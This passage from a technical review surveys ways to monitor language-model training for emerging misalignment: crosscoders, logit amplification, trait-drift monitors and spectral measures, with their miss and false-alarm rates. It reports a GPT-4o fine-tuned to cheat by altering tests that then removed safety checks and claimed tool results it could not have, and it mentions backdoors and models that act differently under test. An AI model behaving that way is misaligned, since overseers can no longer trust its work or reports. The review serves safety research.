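R does not measure direction. If the French feature pointed along (0.7, 0) at checkpoint 60 and (0, 0.7) at checkpoint 80, R would still be 0.5, although a fixed probe fitted to the old direction would no longer detect the feature. The developer can find the rotation by comparing the two directions.

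An R of 0.5 also doesn't guarantee that the model can still use the feature. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways further training can make a network lose an ability. A feature can fade, which lowers R. It can also rotate until it overlaps with other features, or change direction without the later layers adapting to the new direction, and in both cases R can stay at 0.5.

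### Grammar features in three language models

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study how models learn grammar. They chose Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, three open models with about 1 billion parameters each. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and learned from the middle layer's activations on 400 million tokens.

The researchers chose checkpoints by looking for jumps in the model's accuracy at matching verbs to subjects and for changes in its activations. Pythia's accuracy rose from chance, about 50%, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens.

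| Model | Checkpoints chosen, by training tokens |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

Most of the comparisons covered three checkpoints at a time. Replacing a model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction usually raised the model's loss by less than 0.2, even at early checkpoints.

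The relative decoder norm shows that a feature exists but not what the model uses it for. Bayazit and colleagues therefore measured each feature's indirect effect on a task. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the correct verb is "are" and the wrong one is "is". They calculated

m = log p(wrong) − log p(correct)

and defined the indirect effect as the amount by which m rises when the feature is set to zero. The relative indirect effect, or RelIE, is each checkpoint's share of the total, ignoring signs. If removing a feature raises m by 0.1, 1.0 and 0.9 at three checkpoints, its RelIE is (0.05, 0.50, 0.45), so the feature hardly mattered at the earliest checkpoint and mattered about equally at the other two. Because the calculation ignores signs, a feature that helped at one checkpoint and did harm at another would look shared. The researchers also estimated the effects from gradients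 and did not remove every feature in turn.

The table gives RelIE for some of the features they identified in Pythia-1B.

| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
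| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The early features respond to particular words and endings, while the later ones respond to grammatical categories. The last two features became important mainly after 4 billion tokens, when the model's accuracy had already levelled off. An evaluation of this ability would have shown almost no change while the model was still reorganising how it performed the task.

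In BLOOM, many early features worked in only one language, and later ones covered several. Accuracy was similar after 55 billion and 341 billion training tokens, but by the later checkpoint the languages, especially those written in the Latin alphabet, shared more of their most important features. Most of Hindi's overlap with the other languages came from features for punctuation and brackets.

Nobody had to choose a concept before fitting these crosscoders, but RelIE requires a task with right and wrong answers. A developer who used RelIE to find dangerous features would first have to specify the danger, as with a probe.

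### Features across a whole pretraining run

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to many more checkpoints, using 32 of the 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, including 20 from before step 10,000 of a 143,000-step run. The crosscoders shown in their overview had 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger one.

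Two patterns were common. Some features existed in the untrained network, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some slowly, and peaked at various later times. Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints, but this is not the same as 60% of training, because most of the checkpoints come from the first 7% of the run.

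More complex features tended to appear later. Claude Sonnet 4 rated 100 features for complexity from 1 to 5, and the ratings correlated weakly with when each feature peaked (0.31, or about a tenth of the variation). In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token formed around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Features that help continue a repeated sequence, or that depend on wider context, mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues also used gradients to connect the development of features with improvements on tasks.

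Around step 1,000, the directions of most features rotated by about 90 degrees. A probe fitted before then would probably have failed soon afterwards. One fitted later would have had a better chance of lasting, because the directions then rotated more slowly.

### A crosscoder that needs only weights

He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to part of the network itself. A language model's last step is to multiply its final activation by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each token, called a logit:

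logit = h·w

where h is the final activation and w is the token's row. The researchers treated each row in the way that other crosscoders treat an activation, learning one dictionary from all the rows at 32 checkpoints. This requires no text and covers every token in the vocabulary, including rare ones.

They studied three Pythia models, with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and OLMo-2-7B. The dictionaries accounted for 81% to 92% of the variation in the rows. In all three Pythia models, the matrix changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. In OLMo-2-7B, the largest change came 1% to 3% of the way through, but it was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

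In a separate test on Pythia-160M, the researchers trained probes to recognise 35 categories of words, such as nouns for animals, from the rows alone. Median accuracy rose from 50% to 87% over the model's training, and for 33 of the categories accuracy rose most between steps 128 and 1,000.

The matrix can also delay when an ability appears in the model's answers. At step 512, a linear probe on Pythia-6.9B's final activations could identify almost perfectly whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still no better than chance. To test whether the matrix's speed of learning affects this kind of delay, He and colleagues trained 31-million-parameter models with different learning rates for the matrix. A higher rate made the matrix's features peak earlier and closed the gap between the probe and the model's answers sooner, with little effect on the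 final loss.

Here, information clearly appeared inside the model before it showed in the model's behaviour, but the gap was largest early in training and later closed on several tasks. Ge and colleagues, He and colleagues, and, earlier, Song and colleagues all found major changes in roughly the first 1% of Pythia's training, long before a dangerous ability would probably form.

### When shared features look new

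The sparsity penalty can make an old feature appear new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this happens.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a weak feature's decoder length to zero at one checkpoint, even though the feature is present there. Suppose only one feature is active, its activation f is fixed at 1 and the penalty weight λ is 1. If the feature's true length at a checkpoint is s, the crosscoder learns the length u that minimises (s − u)² + u, which is s − 0.5, or zero if s is below 0.5. A feature with a true length of 0.4 at the earlier checkpoint and 2 at the later one therefore gets lengths of 0 and 1.5. Its relative decoder norm is 1, so it looks entirely new, although the correct value is 0.83.

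In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents the same concept with a different feature at each checkpoint. Suppose the concept's decoder vector has length 1 at both checkpoints and its activation is f. One shared feature adds f × (1 + 1) = 2f to the sparsity penalty. Two features, one for each checkpoint, add f + f, which is also 2f. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared feature, even though it is the correct description.

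Minder and colleagues developed a check called latent scaling. For each feature that looked new, they measured how much of it they needed to explain the earlier model's activations, compared with the later model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is new, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They applied this check to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoder identified 3,176 features as belonging only to the chat model, but most of them failed the check.

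They then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features. For a batch of n texts and an average allowance of k features per text, it keeps the nk strongest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. This removes the penalty on length that shrank weak features. A concept stored as two features also uses two places in the allowance, so a single shared feature is more efficient. With this crosscoder, most of the features that looked new passed the check.

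Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affected behaviour by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the rest of the chat model. Over the first nine tokens examined, the half of the features that looked newest removed 50% of the difference from the normal chat model's predictions, while the other half removed 6%. The features included ones for refusing harmful requests and for users stating false information. However, over full answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the features did.

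These problems could also affect the pretraining studies. The crosscoder loss that Bayazit and colleagues give uses the same kind of penalty. RelIE does not avoid them, because a feature whose length has shrunk to zero at a checkpoint will also appear to have no effect there. Ge and colleagues used a different penalty, which puts less pressure on strong features to shrink.

Jiralerspong and Bricken addressed another bias: a crosscoder tends to learn shared features first because it has to reconstruct both models. Their dedicated feature crosscoder reserves some features for each model and sets their length in the other model to zero. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, the dedicated feature crosscoder recovered more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder but also produced more false alarms.

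They also compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. The new design found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and several for pro-China narratives in Qwen, while the standard crosscoder found only one broad pro-China feature. If a developer used this design on neighbouring checkpoints, the crosscoder could assign concepts to the features reserved for the later checkpoint even when the model had learned nothing new. The design sets the length of these features to zero at the earlier checkpoint, so a zero length there would not be evidence that the concepts were new.

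### Using a crosscoder during a run

Nearly all of these results are retrospective. Bayazit and colleagues included the final checkpoint in each set of comparisons, and Ge and colleagues fitted their crosscoders to checkpoints from the whole run. Later checkpoints therefore helped determine which features the crosscoders learned. A crosscoder may have learned a feature that is faint at checkpoint 70 only because the feature is strong at checkpoint 100. A developer at checkpoint 70 would not yet have had the later checkpoint.

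The choice of checkpoints can change the results. In He and colleagues' main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of features peaked early and then faded. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%.

A live monitor can use only past checkpoints, and comparing each one with the checkpoint just before it can hide slow growth. Suppose a feature's length grows by 0.05 at every checkpoint, from 0 at checkpoint 70 to 1 at checkpoint 90. Comparing checkpoints 80 and 81 gives R = 0.55/(0.50 + 0.55), or about 0.52, so the feature looks shared. Comparing 70 and 80 gives R = 1. Comparing 70 and 71 would also give 1 in principle, but a feature with a length of only 0.05 could easily go undetected. The developer should compare each new checkpoint with an older one as well as with the one just before it.

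Fitting a new crosscoder to each pair of checkpoints brings back the original problem of matching features, because each crosscoder has its own feature numbering. For fine-tuning, an alternative is stage-wise model diffing, in which researchers track a dictionary's features as the model and its data change. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, this separates the effects of the model and the data more clearly than a crosscoder does. A developer would normally have what the method requires, which is two checkpoints of the same model and the data used to train them.

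Rare features are also easy to miss. Suppose a feature for hacking reduces the squared reconstruction error by 1 on one token in 100,000, while another feature reduces it by 0.01 on one token in 100. The common feature improves the average ten times as much, so a dictionary of limited size is more likely to include it. Stecher and colleagues counted a feature as present only if it was active on at least 0.5% of their sampled tokens, which would exclude the hacking feature. Adding text about hacking would make the feature less rare, but, as with the LLC, this requires suspecting the danger first.

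Someone then has to interpret the features. Reading the 3,176 candidates from Minder and colleagues' standard crosscoder would take about 53 hours at one minute each. Language models can describe the features, but a person still has to decide which ones matter. OpenAI found more of the features that influenced misalignment when it ranked them by their estimated effect on a model's output than when it ranked them by how much their activity had changed. Ranking by effect requires an output to explain, so it is more useful for investigating bad behaviour than for discovering it.

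Crosscoders can also make a change in how a model uses a concept look like a new concept. Minder and colleagues could not tell whether a feature was new to the chat model or was an existing concept that had become active in different situations. A change in use may matter just as much for monitoring. For example, a developer would want to know if a model that already understands deception starts to represent it while planning its own answers.

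Developers have nevertheless applied model diffing to large models. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic used it for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, to track how behaviour related to recognising evaluations emerged over training. This supports using model diffing to explain a change, but does not show that it gave a warning before the behaviour appeared.

### Amplifying the difference in outputs

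A developer can also compare what two checkpoints write. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that a language model asked to compare answers from two models performed about as well as a method based on sparse features. But comparing ordinary answers works poorly if a dangerous answer appears only once in 10,000 attempts.

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) proposes exaggerating the difference. Before choosing each token, the developer runs both checkpoints on the text so far and calculates

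amplified logits = later logits + α(later logits − earlier logits)

where α sets the strength of the amplification. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and training has raised the odds of the harmful one from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. With α = 1, the odds rise by another factor of ten, to 1 in 100. With α = 2, they become 1 in 10.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested amplification on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct after fine-tuning it on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. On an unrelated question about marriage, the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. Amplification raised this to one in 30. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, a developer would need to sample about 30,000 ordinary answers or about 90 amplified ones.

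In the test most relevant to monitoring, Goodfire asked successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B from reinforcement learning to say something hurtful about a birthday party.

| Point in the reinforcement learning run | Ordinary answers that complied | Amplified answers that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Before it began | 0 in 50,000 | – |
| After 5% | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| After 30% | 1 in 300 | – |
| At the end | 1 in 100 | – |

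Amplification revealed the tendency long before ordinary sampling did. This is promising evidence of early warning, but it comes from one mild request to one small model. The amplification was also very strong (α = 20), and Goodfire did not report how often the same setting would produce harmful answers in a run that turned out to be safe, so a developer cannot estimate the false alarm rate.

Goodfire stresses that amplification helps find a behaviour but overestimates how common it is. The same α can also have very different effects on different pairs of checkpoints. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how far the amplified predictions move from the originals. It also runs the comparison in reverse, away from the fine-tuned model, to bring out failures that training has suppressed. A developer who amplified only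 what training had added could miss a dangerous behaviour that training had made rarer but not eliminated.

Amplification requires no dictionary and produces answers people can read directly. But the developer must still choose the prompts, and a prompt unrelated to the danger may reveal nothing. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind has built agents that write their own prompts and adjust them as they search for differences between two models. The team found that even very simple agents could reliably find interesting differences, and argues that a fixed set of prompts may miss rare differences.

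## Sensitivity and lead time in direct comparisons

The results so far come from different models, tasks and definitions of danger, so they can't show which method would have given the earliest warning. Finding out requires testing the competing signals on the same checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues did this for emergent misalignment, the broad harmfulness that can follow narrow fine-tuning. Another study compared spectral measures with held-out loss, and OpenAI researchers compared an internal feature with a behavioural test. These comparisons don't include the LLC or crosscoders, and they cover misalignment or damage to the model, not dangerous capabilities such as hacking.

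### Turning seven traits into an alarm

Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B). They tracked seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and confidence.

For each trait, they wrote five instructions that embodied it and five that contradicted it. One instruction for harmlessness told the model to refuse requests that could cause harm, and its opposite told the model to ignore safety and ethics. They combined every instruction with 30 questions, which gave 150 activations for each set of five, and took the difference between the two sets' averages. They scaled this difference to length 1 to get the trait's direction, d. They calculated the directions once, before fine-tuning, so the directions work as fixed probes.

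Every 10 training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations. For each trait they then calculated

drift = (h_k − h_0)·d / |h_0|

where h_k is the average at checkpoint k and h_0 is the average before fine-tuning. Suppose the average moves from (6, 8), which has length 10, to (5, 8.5). If the direction for harmlessness is (1, 0), the drift is −1/10, or −0.1. If the direction for power-seeking is (−0.6, 0.8), the drift is +0.1.

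A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then converts the seven drift values into a predicted share of misaligned answers. Nghiem and colleagues fitted one forest per model, using a total of 624 checkpoints from fine-tuning on insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture in which the model obeys a few harmful requests. The 468 test checkpoints came from 36 runs on three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtly false professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted share exceeds 6%, the same threshold that defines a dangerous checkpoint.

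The labels rest on a small behavioural test. Each checkpoint answered 72 questions once, and GPT-4o graded the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. Answers below 30 counted as misaligned, and the researchers left out refusals, stray code and incoherent text. If all 72 answers count, a checkpoint is labelled dangerous when at least five are misaligned. A checkpoint with a true misalignment rate of 4% would therefore be labelled dangerous about 16% of the time, and one with a true rate of 8% would be labelled safe about 31% of the time. Regrading the final checkpoints' answers with another company's model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the same label in all 36 runs. This rules out one grader's quirks as the explanation for the labels, but not chance variation in the answers themselves.

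### Misses and false alarms on the same checkpoints

Nghiem and colleagues also fitted each rival signal to the calibration runs and tested it on the same 468 checkpoints. For most rivals, the table shows the version with the fewest misses on the test data, which favours the rivals slightly.

| What the monitor measures | Miss rate | False alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven alignment traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
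| Persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven main directions of drift, found from the data | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Size of the activation drift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| 256 sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Seven unrelated traits, such as formality and humour | 36.9% | – | – |
| Seven random directions | 43.9% | – | – |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

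The trait monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones. Training loss, which every developer already records, missed 102 of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 40 of the safe ones. Evidently, the loss can fall smoothly as a model learns bad advice, even while the model's character changes.

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced persona vectors in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait and automatically produces a direction for it, again as a difference between two averages. For their comparison, Nghiem and colleagues generated 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful answers from each model and kept those that clearly showed the contrast. The resulting monitor caught nearly as many dangerous checkpoints as the seven traits did, but it also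 flagged a quarter of the safe ones. A random forest reduced its false alarms to 8.4% but raised its misses to 14.7%.

Different kinds of fine-tuning can move a model equally far along a single direction, so measuring only that direction can fail to distinguish them. One axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation in the seven drift values, and movement along it mainly meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. Two Llama runs ended at almost the same point on this axis, but the one trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the one trained on subtle misinformation gave 29.2%. The full monitor could distinguish them because their profiles across all seven traits differed.

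This test did not require all seven traits, however. Using only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility gave the same decisions as the full set, and honesty alone missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints. The choice of traits still mattered, because a monitor that used harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking missed every dangerous Llama checkpoint. A developer could reasonably have picked those three, because they had the best worst-case score of any set of three on the calibration data.

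Some of the trait monitor's advantage also comes from the random forest. With ridge regression, a linear method, the seven-trait monitor missed 16.6% and gave false alarms on 21.1% of safe checkpoints, which is worse overall than the directions found from the data. With gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, it missed 2.3% and gave false alarms on 11.6%. The calibration data did not clearly favour the forest over gradient boosting, so the forest's 2.0% false alarm rate may be lower than a developer would have achieved.

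With gradient boosting, the sparse features had an AUROC of 0.975, close to that of the traits, but missed 41.9% of dangerous checkpoints. Their predictions were mostly in the right order but often too low to reach the 6% threshold. The dictionary had only 256 features, learned from a small sample of activations, so this result is weak evidence about the much larger dictionaries described in the last section.

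### Harmless runs as a control

A monitor that reacted to any fine-tuning would be useless. To check for this, Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of answers that endorse recklessness in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each of the same prompts. They trained every model three times on each version, so paired runs differed only in the answers. After training, the models trained on reckless answers gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, compared with at most 0.5% for those trained on safe answers.

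The safe answers moved Llama and Qwen well over half as far as the reckless ones did, but the drift was distributed differently among the traits. As a result, the misalignment the monitor predicted was only 21% as high for Llama and 39% as high for Qwen as it was with the reckless answers. Across all 312 checkpoints, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and gave false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones.

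All six misses came at checkpoints where 6.1% to 8.3% of answers were misaligned. Four were on Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints and never went far past the threshold. The monitor is much better at detecting pronounced misalignment than the mild misalignment an early warning system has to detect.

### How early the alarms came

Of the 36 main test runs, 24 became dangerous. The trait monitor raised its alarm before the model's behaviour crossed the danger threshold in 4 of these runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in 4. The mean lead time was 0.4 steps and the median was zero. The researchers tested only every 10 steps, so they could not have detected a lead shorter than that, but the monitor did not consistently lead by even one interval. They conclude that it is mainly useful for screening checkpoints with little compute.

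All of the early alarms came during training on financial advice. The alarm came 10 steps early in each of the three Llama runs and 20 steps early in one Qwen run. The five false alarms mentioned earlier came from these same four runs, before the model turned dangerous. This is encouraging, because the runs that turned dangerous contained only 38% of the safe checkpoints. But three of the false alarms came from the same model on the same data and the other two from a single run, so the five are far from independent. An even split of four early and four late alarms is also about what ordinary prediction errors around the true crossing would produce.

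The monitor's design makes early alarms less likely, because Nghiem and colleagues fitted it to the share of misaligned answers at the same checkpoint. A perfect version would sound exactly at the crossing, with no lead time. A developer who wanted earlier warning could instead fit the monitor to the share measured 20 or 30 steps later. It might then detect differences between runs that are about to become dangerous and runs that are not, if any exist.

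De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, trained probes in roughly this way to warn that a model is about to fall into a repetitive loop while writing a single response. They trained the probes to respond from 256 tokens before the loop begins. On one 8-billion-parameter model, probes at every layer had an AUROC above 0.96, but the best layer flagged seven times as much of the 256-token warning period as the worst. A rule based only on the response's length had a nearly perfect AUROC but could never warn, because it fired on the last token. The experiment did not involve training checkpoints, but it is a good reason not to infer early warning from the trait monitor's AUROC of 0.989.

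### When the conditions change

Nghiem and colleagues also applied the monitor to runs that differed from the calibration runs. The table gives the results for the random forest.

| What changed | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (main test) | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Wording of the trait instructions | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| All weights trained, instead of a small added set (LoRA) | 21.7% | 0% |
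| New model: Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 0% | 7.4% |
| New model: Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 100% | 0% |
| Calibration without harmful advice | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| Calibration without harmful advice or extreme sports | 68.0% | 0% |
| Model already misaligned at the start | 100% | 0% |

In the worst failures, the monitor gives no warning. On the larger Qwen model, it raised no alarm at any of 117 checkpoints, although 55 were dangerous, so a developer would have seen the same record as in a safe run.

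In several cases the signal was still informative, but the original alarm threshold no longer worked well. Under full fine-tuning, AUROC was still 0.93, but the drift reached its final level within 10 steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA, and the predictions were too low. Lowering the alarm threshold to 3.5% would have cut misses to 8.9%, with false alarms at 2.6%. Nghiem and colleagues found that value using the test labels, which a developer in a live run would not have. Refitting the monitor on the larger Qwen model's own calibration runs reduced its misses from 100% to 16.4%.

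The calibration data also have to include enough dangerous checkpoints. When the researchers left out both harmful advice and extreme sports, the data included three dangerous checkpoints for Llama and none for Qwen or Gemma, and the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint on those models. Mistral still had 65, most of them from the runs on insecure code and harmful requests, and its monitor missed only 1.9% even though it had not been calibrated on harmful advice. A monitor calibrated on one kind of misalignment can therefore detect another, but the developer first has to produce some dangerous models deliberately.

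The failure on models that start out misaligned is harder to fix. The monitor measures movement from the starting point, and a model that starts in a bad state may not move far. With the alarm level at 5% or 10%, a recalibrated monitor flagged every checkpoint, including the safe ones. It separated the checkpoints moderately well, with 21% misses and 10% false alarms, only when the researchers also raised the definition of danger to about 22% misaligned answers.

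Longer runs can cause false alarms because harmless drift builds up. In a 626-step run on ordinary instructions, an alarm based only on distance along the main axis flagged about 69% of checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues replaced it with one that also uses the step number, and calibrated it with a long harmless run. The new alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint on all four models, and its only false alarms were on Gemma, at a rate of 2.8%. These results were sensitive to the alarm's threshold, however, which was a predicted probability of 50%. At 40%, it would have flagged a quarter of Qwen's harmless checkpoints, and at 60% it would have missed 26% of Llama's dangerous ones.

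### Rank against held-out loss

*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) gave structure-agnostic measures a stricter test of timing. It concerns damage to the model itself, such as forgetting or overfitting, rather than danger to others. It is still relevant because a developer could use the same spectral measures to decide when something has gone wrong.

Wang trained Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, on ordinary instructions for 300 steps, then split the run into four branches of 600 steps each. One branch continued normally, one used a learning rate 15 times too high, one repeated the same eight examples, and one switched to school mathematics at eight times the normal learning rate. Because all four branches started from the same checkpoint, we know exactly when the trouble started. Wang repeated the experiment with three random seeds and measured every branch every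 10 steps.

RankMe, the effective number of directions in a network's activations, can rise or fall when training damages the network. In separate runs of 1,000 steps, repeating eight examples raised held-out loss from 2.53 to 4.43 and RankMe from 813 to 878, although people usually expect a deteriorating network's activations to collapse into fewer directions. The high learning rate also did damage, but there RankMe fell. These RankMe results come from centred activations. Without centring, RankMe rose in two of the three branches with the high learning rate, so the choice of whether to centre can reverse the apparent direction of change.

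Wang therefore gave each of five spectral measures an alarm in both directions. The alarms used a running total,

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − 0.5)

where z_t is the number of standard deviations by which the latest reading exceeds the healthy average. A matching total tracks readings below the average. Three readings in a row at 5 standard deviations would bring the total to 13.5, which is about the level at which the most sensitive alarms fired. A reading close to the average lets the total shrink again. Held-out loss had a simpler alarm, set at three standard deviations above its healthy average.

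For each seed, Wang set the thresholds using only the healthy branches of the other two seeds. This gave nine cases, three for each kind of damage.

| Damage | Loss alarm, steps after the split | First spectral alarm | Spectral lead in each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| High learning rate | 10 | 10–20 | 0, −10, −10 |
| Repeated examples | 20–30 | 20–30 | +10, −10, 0 |
| Switch to mathematics | 10 | 20–60 | −10, −20, −50 |

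The spectral alarms detected the damage every time, but only once earlier than the loss alarm, and then by a single measurement. They also gave false alarms in all three healthy branches, after 60, 450 and 460 steps, while the loss alarm gave none. Readings varied more between healthy runs than within any one of them, so two runs were too few to establish a normal range.

Held-out loss was hard for the other measures to beat. Wang calculated it on about 31,000 tokens of fixed text, so it hardly fluctuated, and a rise of about 0.03 was enough to trigger the alarm. The study also used held-out loss to define damage. Unlike the loss, the spectral measures helped distinguish between kinds of damage, since a rising rank indicated overfitting to repeated examples and a falling rank indicated the other kinds.

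In the mathematics branches, the model's loss on mathematics fell from 1.40 to 1.10 while its loss on the original text rose from 2.58 to 2.98. The alarms correctly signaled that the model was forgetting something, but the model was also learning mathematics as intended. A model could gain a dangerous skill in the same way, and neither the rank nor the loss on general text would identify that skill.

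### A feature that rose while the test score was zero

OpenAI's evidence is more favourable to internal signals. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They fine-tuned the model on bad advice or insecure code and looked for features that had become more active on 44 test prompts. They then added the 1,000 most promising features to the original model's activations, one at a time, and checked whether its answers became misaligned.

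The strongest feature was a "toxic persona" one, which responds in ordinary text to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned versions behave better. In the main fine-tuned set, the increase in its activity perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

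The early-warning result comes from models trained on mixtures of good and bad examples. With insecure code, mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the 6,000 examples were bad. With subtly wrong health advice, it appeared at 25%. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5%, where the misalignment score was zero.

Each mixture produced a separate model, so the comparison shows what happens as the data get worse but doesn't measure lead time within a run. A developer training on a fixed mixture of 5% bad examples would have seen the feature rise but might never have seen the behaviour. To measure lead time, the OpenAI team would have had to track the feature and the test results across the checkpoints of one run.

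A model can also score zero while misbehaving at a low rate. If it gave misaligned answers 1% of the time, a test of 44 questions, each asked once, would find none 64% of the time. The feature may therefore have detected misalignment that was already present but too rare for the test to find. That would be a useful gain in sensitivity, but a developer could get some of it by asking more questions.

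The OpenAI team found another such case in a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to cheat at programming, for example by changing the tests meant to check its code. This model also scored 0% on the main misalignment test. The toxic persona feature was more active in it than in a model trained on honest solutions, though less active than in broadly misaligned models. Other behavioural tests then showed that the cheating model was more likely to claim results from tools it could not use, to remove safety checks to finish a task faster, and to invent facts about events after its training data ended.

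Here the internal feature matched behaviour that the main test had missed. But the researchers already suspected that cheating might lead to subtler misconduct and had chosen tests for it. Wang and colleagues call the evidence "suggestive" and note that their setting was easy, because they knew which behaviour to look for and compared models before and after a brief, narrow fine-tuning.

### When behaviour supplies the labels

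Under the scoring that Nghiem and colleagues used, the models trained on OpenAI's 5% mixtures would be labelled safe because the behavioural test found nothing. Every alarm from the feature would then count as false, even though another study could treat the same reading as an early warning.

Suppose 15 of 100 checkpoints are truly dangerous, but the behavioural test detects only 10 of them. If internal monitors are scored against that test, a perfect monitor flags all 15 and five of its alarms count as false, for a false alarm rate of 5.6%. A monitor that simply reproduces the test's results gets a perfect score, even though it misses a third of the dangerous checkpoints. This kind of experiment cannot show that an internal signal catches what the behavioural test misses, because every such catch is scored as a mistake.

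Fitting the monitor to the labels makes the problem worse. If some models in the calibration runs are misaligned but answer the 72 questions well, the random forest learns to classify their internal states as safe and will tend to miss similar states later. A fixed direction, such as a single persona vector, is less prone to this error, although someone still has to use labelled checkpoints to choose its threshold.

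Wang's study of rank has the same difficulty, except that it used held-out loss to define damage. A spectral measure that detected harm to the model before the loss changed would therefore have looked like a false alarm unless the loss rose later.

A researcher can sometimes check an alarm by waiting to see whether the model turns dangerous. If it does, the alarm was probably right, as with the five alarms that Nghiem and colleagues recorded. Waiting cannot confirm an alarm about a danger that never appears in the tests. It also makes a monitor look better when most runs would turn dangerous anyway, as two-thirds did in that study.

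Another option is to judge the monitor with a different, preferably stronger test. Nghiem and colleagues tried a second set of 140 prompts with different questions and grading rules, and their monitor matched the results on 96.4% of checkpoints, so it does not depend on one set of questions. But because the monitor agreed with both tests, this result can't show whether it would detect a problem that both had missed. OpenAI's cheating model is more informative on this point because the behavioural tests disagreed, and the internal feature matched the ones that found a problem.

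Researchers can also build the danger in, so that they know which models are dangerous without relying on the test. They could train some models with a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a secret trigger, and train matching models without one. A test without the trigger would score both groups as safe. If an internal monitor could still distinguish the groups at successive checkpoints, it would be detecting something the test could not. Nghiem and colleagues leave hidden backdoors, and models that change their behaviour when they detect a test, to future work.

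## Coverage of risks nobody anticipated

The researchers behind the direct comparisons all knew which danger they were looking for. Their experiments therefore can't show how well a method works against a danger that nobody has thought of, which is the main reason to use structure-agnostic measures at all. The argument for these measures has four premises:

1. A model will sometimes develop dangerous structure of a kind for which nobody has written a test or fitted a probe.
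2. As this structure forms, it changes the network's geometry enough to measure.
3. A developer can tell that change from the many harmless ones.
4. Someone can find out what the change is in time to act on it.

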